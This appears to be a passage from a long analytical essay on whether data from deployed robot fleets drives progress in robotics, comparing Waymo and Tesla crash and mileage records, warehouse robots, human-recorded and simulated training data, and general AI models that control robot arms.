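Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, grew out of Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By September 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

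Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92 million of these in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. For every million miles on surface streets, the cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77, after adjusting for where its cars drive and for injuries that people don't report to the police.

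Outside researchers have reached a similar result on injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. For police-reportable crashes, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies had not published their driverless mileage.

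Waymo's successive reports show how its record changed as the miles accumulated:

| Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | Fewer crashes with any reported injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, over 170 million | 92% | 82% |
| Waymo (2026), over 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| Waymo, 271 million | 95% | 82% |

The latest figure in the middle column rests on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 57, so the apparent steady progress is uncertain. The last column covers far more crashes and has stayed the same while the mileage grew by about 60%. These are running totals, so old miles could hide a recent improvement, but the totals imply that the cars also had roughly 81 to 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the newest 100 million miles.

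One explanation is that many of the remaining crashes are hard for a better policy to prevent. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A car that stops correctly at a red light can still be hit from behind. If such crashes make up much of the remaining total, Waymo's injury rate is approaching a floor like E in the robot model, and more fleet data will barely lower it.

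Crash rates also miss some kinds of progress. Waymo kept its crash rate down while adding new areas, which may take a better driving policy than keeping it down on the same streets.

### Maps, sensors and simulated crashes

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and they use detailed maps prepared in advance. Because the maps show where the lanes are and the sensors measure distances directly, the cars have less to learn from video. Critics cited by Infobae argue that comparing such well-equipped cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

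Simulation can test driving software in crashes that the fleet almost never has. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo used these simulations to test the software rather than train it. Waymo also checks each new software release against safety criteria before using it to drive passengers.

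People remain part of the system too. When a car encounters an unusual situation, it can request information from a remote worker, and Waymo says this help contributes to its ability to expand safely. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Reimer, a researcher at MIT, who describes the service as highly automated, with many people behind the scenes.

Even so, a known problem can return. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways six days later, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere. Nobody was hurt, but a rare kind of mistake stopped the service from driving on freeways and collecting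 new data there.

Waymo's growth matters for the value of b, which measures how strongly a fleet grows as its failures fall. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. eWeek said they might reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026 there were just over half a million, so the latest doubling took about a year and a half. Over part of that period, the fleet kept growing while its injury rate relative to human drivers hardly changed. New permits, new cities and the supply of cars presumably explain much of the growth.

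More rides don't always mean proportionally more paid work, either. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half of its miles carried no passenger. Empty cars still record the road, but the company has to pay for that data without fares to offset the expense.

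### Does the larger fleet lead?

If the volume of fleet data decided the matter, Tesla should be far ahead. Its owners have driven about 66 times as many miles with FSD as Waymo's cars have driven alone. On driverless operation, the order is reversed:

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a person supervising | 18.0 billion with FSD, November 2026 | Not part of its safety record |
| Miles with nobody supervising in the car | 6 million, November 2026 | 271 million, June 2026 |
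| Robotaxis | Over 1,300 | About 4,000 |
| Cities without a supervisor in the car | 7 | More than 10 |
| Main sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |

Waymo now drives about four million miles a week, so it would cover Tesla's six million in around ten days. Data volume alone clearly hasn't been enough. But the companies differ in too many other ways for this to show that fleet data is worth little. Waymo started earlier, gives its cars more sensors and operates in areas it has mapped. Tesla is trying to solve a harder problem, driving on almost any road with cheaper hardware, so it may need much more data to reach the same standard.

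Tesla and Waymo also faced different conditions for releasing software. Tesla could sell FSD while it still made frequent mistakes, because the law holds the driver responsible for supervising it. Waymo had no one in the car to catch a mistake, so it had to make its software reliable first and expand slowly. Tesla's approach brings in far more miles, but drivers often take over, and the recording then doesn't show whether the software would have recovered.

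Supporters of Tesla can argue that its data became useful late, since a fleet might gather recordings for years before the company has a model large enough to use them. Tesla did go from a handful of supervised robotaxis to robotaxis without supervisors in seven cities in 17 months, while Waymo took about four years to go from its first public driverless city to its fourth. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* remarked that Tesla's data alone had not produced a working robotaxi. That remark is now partly out of date, although "alone" is still a fair qualification.

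If Tesla's driverless miles kept doubling every month, they would pass Waymo's June total in less than six months. But Waymo also grew very quickly when its service was small, and most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do. Tesla's late start is consistent with fleet data having helped it cross a threshold, but it is equally consistent with better training methods and a more powerful computer in the car. Tesla has told owners of cars with its older computer that those cars can't support unsupervised driving.

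### Everything else that improved

Version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software shows how hard it is to tell whether an improvement came from fleet data. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* reports Tesla's claim that the "critical intervention rate" improved by a factor of 25. Tesla attributes this to a new vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos. The encoder turns camera images into a form the rest of the network can use. Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or published the baseline. If the claim is correct, one of the company's largest improvements came from footage that its fleet didn't record. Tesla will also use the encoder in its Optimus humanoid, so people could mistakenly credit the cars for an improvement in the robot.

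Waymo's record has a similar problem. Reimer points out that its software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare reliably. Combining them is reasonable for judging whether the service has been safer than human drivers, but it hides how much each release improved. Even Waymo's scaling study, which links better driving to more computation, doesn't separate the effect of the cars' own miles from the other causes of the service's improvement.

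Fleet records are good evidence of whether driving systems are improving and how fast. Tesla's collisions on town streets became rarer, Waymo stayed far safer than human drivers as it grew, and neither company's service has grown at a steadily rising percentage rate. Measuring how much data, algorithms, computing power and engineering each contributed would require an experiment inside the company. Engineers could train the current model on only the recordings that existed two years ago, using the same amount of computation, and compare it with the released version on a fixed set of difficult drives.

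### Warehouse robots

Warehouses use more robots than robotaxi services do, but there is much less public data on how warehouse robots improve. In July 2025, Amazon said it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. It also introduced DeepFleet, a model it had trained on records of robots moving around its warehouses. DeepFleet directs the robots' traffic, and Amazon expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. That figure is the company's own claim, and it covers routing, not how well the robots handle objects.

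Amazon built up this fleet before it had DeepFleet, so DeepFleet can't have caused that growth. A better traffic model could even reduce the number of robots Amazon needs, because each robot would finish its trips sooner. That would make b negative in the robot model. Cheaper deliveries might bring in enough extra orders that Amazon would need more robots after all, but a company won't automatically buy more robots because the ones it has become more productive.

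Covariant comes closer to the loop that Levine describes. Its robot arms picked items in customers' warehouses for several years, and in March 2024 it presented RFM-1, a general model trained partly on recordings from those robots. That August, Amazon hired Covariant's founders and licensed its models. Amazon evidently valued the data, but the data had not led to growth that made Covariant dominant on its own.

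Nomagic relies on conventional control software to let an unfinished model do paid work. Wulfmeier, in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, describes this software as a "harness" that catches the learned model's failures and keeps the system reliable enough for customers. Nomagic says it has a VLA in live operation at a paying customer, handling selected difficult cases. This could ease two of the loop's problems. The model can start work before it meets the customer's standard, and it can encounter situations in which it still fails, which gives the robots more to learn from.

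Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, argues that deployment, rather than pretraining, provides the final gains needed to reach 99.9% reliability. The company says it has collected millions of unusual cases and that learning from deployment helped its vision system outperform general models under the same conditions. It doesn't report success rates before and after, or how many robots it sold as a result. The harness also makes the model's contribution hard to measure, because the older software may be responsible for a completed order. Nomagic plans to adapt the model to a gripper for shoeboxes, which Wulfmeier calls a first direct test of how well experience with one setup carries over to the next.

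## Whether fleet data or other data drives progress

Customers won't put a robot to work until it is useful, and it usually needs a lot of data to become useful. Deepak Pathak of Skild called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in an interview with the newsletter Understanding AI. The first data therefore have to come from somewhere other than deployment. That other source may keep getting cheaper and better after the fleet starts work, and the fleet's own recordings then have to compete with it.

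OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020, mainly because it couldn't get enough data to pretrain its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*. In September 2026 the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, still held only 3,500 hours. Private collections are much larger. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which sells training data, has gathered more than 100,000 hours. Generalist has over 500,000. Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, had passed a million by November, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*.

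### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". The figure is roughly how long a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. Potter puts the largest training sets at tens of trillions of tokens, or pieces of words. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read nonstop at 240 words a minute.

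A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record 20 million hours a year. That is 5,700 times as much as ABC-130K but only about 2,300 years of continuous activity. At that rate the fleet would need 44 years to reach Goldberg's figure, while a million robots would need five months.

But Goldberg's figure is best read as a measure of how unusual the supply of text was, because an hour of reading is an odd unit for robot data. A reader takes in about five tokens a second, while a robot records several camera images and the position of every joint, most of them nearly identical to the ones before. The comparison also leaves out what a VLA has already learned from text and images. The gap could therefore be much smaller than 100,000 years, or larger if the fleet spends its 20 million hours fitting the same part.

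Goldberg proposes conventional engineering, with separate modules for tasks such as planning a motion or rejecting bad sensor readings. Like Nomagic's harness, these modules let a robot do paid work and gather data before its learned policy is good enough to work alone. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, uses this approach. It removes the need for a large dataset before deployment, but only for jobs that engineers can break into well-understood parts.

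### Paying people to record their work

Teleoperation produces the recordings that fit a robot best, because they contain only movements the robot can make. As Potter points out, though, operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the recordings are weakest for delicate work.

Filming people doesn't require a robot, so it is much easier to expand. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps, so it could sell the recordings to robotics companies. Such video lacks a robot's motor commands. Handheld grippers are a compromise, because people using them grasp things roughly as a robot would. Maniformer pays people about $12 per usable hour of housework with its grippers. It rejects much of what they submit, sometimes because they worked too fast.

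Maniformer's app offers promotions for particular tasks, such as feeding pets, washing silverware or sorting packages. A company that needs recordings of a new activity can ask for them, whereas a fleet owner has to find a customer who wants a robot to do that activity.

If 1% of what the 10,000 robots record is new enough to be useful, they supply 200,000 useful hours a year. At $12 an hour, collecting the same number of hours from people with grippers would cost about $2.4 million, or $240 per robot a year. No company would deploy a robot for $240 worth of data, so customers' payments have to justify the deployment. Even 100,000 years of gripper recordings would cost about $10.5 billion, close to OpenAI's reported operating loss in its latest quarter.

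However, data that people collect with a gripper can't replace all robot data. It contains none of the robot's own mistakes, and the 96 phone-packing robots needed data from their own successes and failures to get from 79% to 98%. Karl Pertsch, who helped organize the Open X-Embodiment dataset, told Davison that human data is "not a silver bullet" because models need a lot of robot data to learn fine control.

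Robots can nevertheless learn a lot from recordings of people. The humanoid maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were not in its training data, where the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Pretraining on the company's recordings of human behaviour raised the share of tasks completed from 9% to 56%, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The robot still fails too often for most customers, but it has far less left to learn than it would without the pretraining.

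### Simulated practice

Simulation has already replaced real data for walking. Figure trained a walking policy on millions of attempts by a virtual copy of its robot, and the policy worked on the real machine. Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and the model could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

Hand skills are harder to learn this way. A virtual robot that starts by moving at random may try to hammer in a nail millions of times without succeeding, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. In a 2017 experiment, researchers had to reward intermediate steps as well, and training took 50 hours. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours, and the robot hammered less awkwardly. A small amount of human data can therefore greatly reduce the simulated practice needed.

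The simulator also has to get the physics right. The awkward grip that the robot found in 2017 probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer, because the simulator didn't model friction perfectly. Roboticists call such differences between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried to overcome it by varying the simulations. Its researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated recordings, more than ABC-130K contains, in 94,200 different environments, and varied details such as the robot's cameras. A model trained on these recordings could then do several tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. But the researchers used only rigid objects and objects with simple moving parts. They left tight insertions, cloth, rope, food and liquids as open problems, and much of what laundry and kitchen robots do involves these.

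Learned world models could fill part of this gap. They learn from video to predict what will happen next, so engineers don't have to write equations for how a towel crumples. According to Epoch AI, the humanoid maker 1X derives robot actions from such a model. However, a predicted video can look convincing and still be physically wrong. In a simulated test with 120 tasks, Nvidia's 16-billion-parameter world model succeeded 36.8% of the time and π0.5 28.0%, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). So the approach is competitive, though neither success rate is high enough for paid work.

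| Source of data | Example of its size | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working fleet | 20 million hours a year from 10,000 robots | Labels and corrections, since customers pay for the work | Repetition |
| Teleoperation | 3,500 hours in the largest open set of demonstrations | A robot and an operator for every hour | Operators often can't feel contact |
| People with grippers or cameras | Over a million hours at Maniformer | About $12 per usable hour with grippers | None of the robot's own mistakes |
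| Physics simulation | 5,704 hours at Ai2 | Computation and building the scenes | Friction, cloth, food and liquids |
| Learned world models | Depends on the supply of video | Computation | Convincing but wrong predictions |

### A general model that can move robot arms

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model developed without a robot fleet and released mainly for using computers, began to compete with specialized robot policies. When Robocurve, which tests AI models on real robots, had Astra control a pair of robot arms directly, the model put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. Robocurve's co-founder told Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde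 Küche auf*.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger evaluation of Astra. At each turn, Astra received three camera images, the arms' positions and a description of the task, and chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software converted these targets into joint movements. Astra had no fine-tuning for the test. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks, it succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts. The best of 40 public robot policies averaged 19.3%, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 reached 0.9% with the same controls.

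Astra's average conceals an extraordinary range:

| Simulated task | Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange tiles to form the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the task, and worst when it was moving precisely or at the right time. It also received written explanations of the tasks, which the robot policies did not. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* adds that Astra might not have come first if the test had included a couple more tasks of the kind it was weak at. The ranking is therefore less informative than the jump from GPT-5.5, which happened without any change to the robot or its controls.

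In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time on RoboDojo at its highest effort setting, nearly triple Astra's rate about two months earlier. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues ran Astra at medium effort, but the increase is far faster than any in the fleet records.

These models are still too slow and expensive for most jobs. In Nvidia's test on the same 120 simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked as a coding agent, compared with 51.0% for the best specialized model on the leaderboard. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that each success cost about $36 with the coding agent. Direct control cost about $2 per success, but Astra took almost 19 seconds per decision, while π0.5 takes milliseconds.

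Some problems are easy to fix. Robocurve gave Astra tools to vary its speed and send several commands at once, and the median time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the cost of an attempt fell from $164 to $13. Grasping seems harder to fix. In a simulated humanoid test that November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first among nine models, but none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

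Vedder credits Astra's robot control to its pretraining on both first-person video and teleoperation recordings, and describes it as the first publicly released model of its kind pretrained on both. Its general spatial reasoning, which also lets it build detailed 3D models, may also have contributed. Neither explanation involves a working fleet, which the deployment loop requires. OpenAI has yet to show its own humanoid in public, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to do so in 2027.

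Even a slow model can help start a fleet by teaching a faster one. At $2 per success, 1,000 simulated demonstrations would cost about $2,000, and no operator would have to record them. But the demonstrations would show hesitant movement and include few of the precise tasks that Astra usually fails.

### Copies of real workplaces

Vedder thinks robots need large-scale reinforcement learning, which language models have had since about 2024. A model that only imitates text learns to guess confidently, because a guess often resembles the right answer more than "I don't know" does. It also bases later output on its own earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning reduced both problems by having models attempt mathematics and coding tasks and scoring the results. Developers now use most of their training computation for it. Robot models still learn mostly by imitation, and Vedder expects them to remain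 unreliable until they can practise on a similar scale.

A language model can practise on thousands of copies of a problem at once, but a robot in a real kitchen has only that kitchen to practise in and may break things. Vedder proposes "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means building a physics simulation from a real scene, letting the policy practise there, and returning the improved policy to the real robot. Practice would then suit the places where robots work, which randomly varied simulations can't guarantee.

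AI systems have started to do the first step themselves. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech had Astra direct a small humanoid around a kitchen it had never seen. Astra used the robot's cameras and laser scanner to build a simulated copy of the room, which helped the robot remember where things were. The robot threw away spoiled milk and fetched medicine from a drawer. The project has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot used the copy as a memory rather than a place to practise. But in the earlier experiment, most of the control programs that a coding agent got to work in simulation also worked on real robot arms.

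If engineers could reproduce one rare failure in simulation and vary it, instead of waiting for the fleet to record 50 examples, they would need only about a fiftieth as much robot work. The simulation would have to include whatever caused the failure, but cameras often miss possible causes such as the stickiness of a bag or the weight of a half-empty bottle.

Deployed robots would still provide the scenes and failures to learn from, but most of the practice would be simulated. A company would therefore gain most from having robots in many different places.

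### Who would lead

Recordings of people, simulation and general models may lower the threshold at which deployment pays for itself, after which the fleet's own data becomes the main driver of progress. Or these other sources may improve so fast that fleet data never becomes more than a minor input.

If outside data mainly serves to start the loop, the companies with the most varied customers should lead. Every competitor could buy the same general model and the same human recordings, but only a company with robots at work would know how they fail on the job. Russ Tedrake argues in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) that robotics companies have machines in real factories and that the experience helps them adapt to each task. He runs the startup Walden Robotics, so he has an interest in this being true.

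If outside data makes the loop minor, whoever trains the best general model should have the advantage, and a company without robots could overtake one with thousands. OpenAI has acted as though it expects this. In November 2026 it dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to its main research group. Its reason was nearly the opposite of the one it had in 2020. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that at the start of the year OpenAI had expected robotics to grow out of video models such as Sora, but it later concluded that its general models could do the work. The company was also cutting costs, so its decision is weak evidence about robotics.

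Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University sees the move as a sign that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem. But Shi still expects robots to need small specialized models that run on board, because large ones are slow and depend on a connection. The two kinds can also be combined. On part of RoboDojo, Astra and π0.5 together succeeded 48% of the time and used little more than half as many tokens as Astra alone, according to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). If such combinations become the norm, AI laboratories might supply the large models for understanding and robotics companies the small ones for precise movement.

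The evidence so far points to a similar division for data. Outside sources have recently done more than fleets to widen the range of tasks robots can attempt, while robots' own experience has done more to make them reliable at a particular job. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, Astra succeeded only 4% of the time, while one specialized policy reached 20%. This division counts against the argument that deployment starts an accelerating loop. If new general models, rather than data from earlier jobs, prepare robots for new work, robots could spread very quickly while their own data contributed little to the acceleration.

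A robotics company could test whether fleet data drives its own progress. Each time it adopted a new general model, it could train one copy with its fleet's recordings and one without, then compare them on jobs the fleet had never done. If the advantage from fleet data grew with each new model, that would favour companies with robots at work. If the advantage shrank towards zero, a large fleet would still earn money but offer little protection against a rival with a better model.
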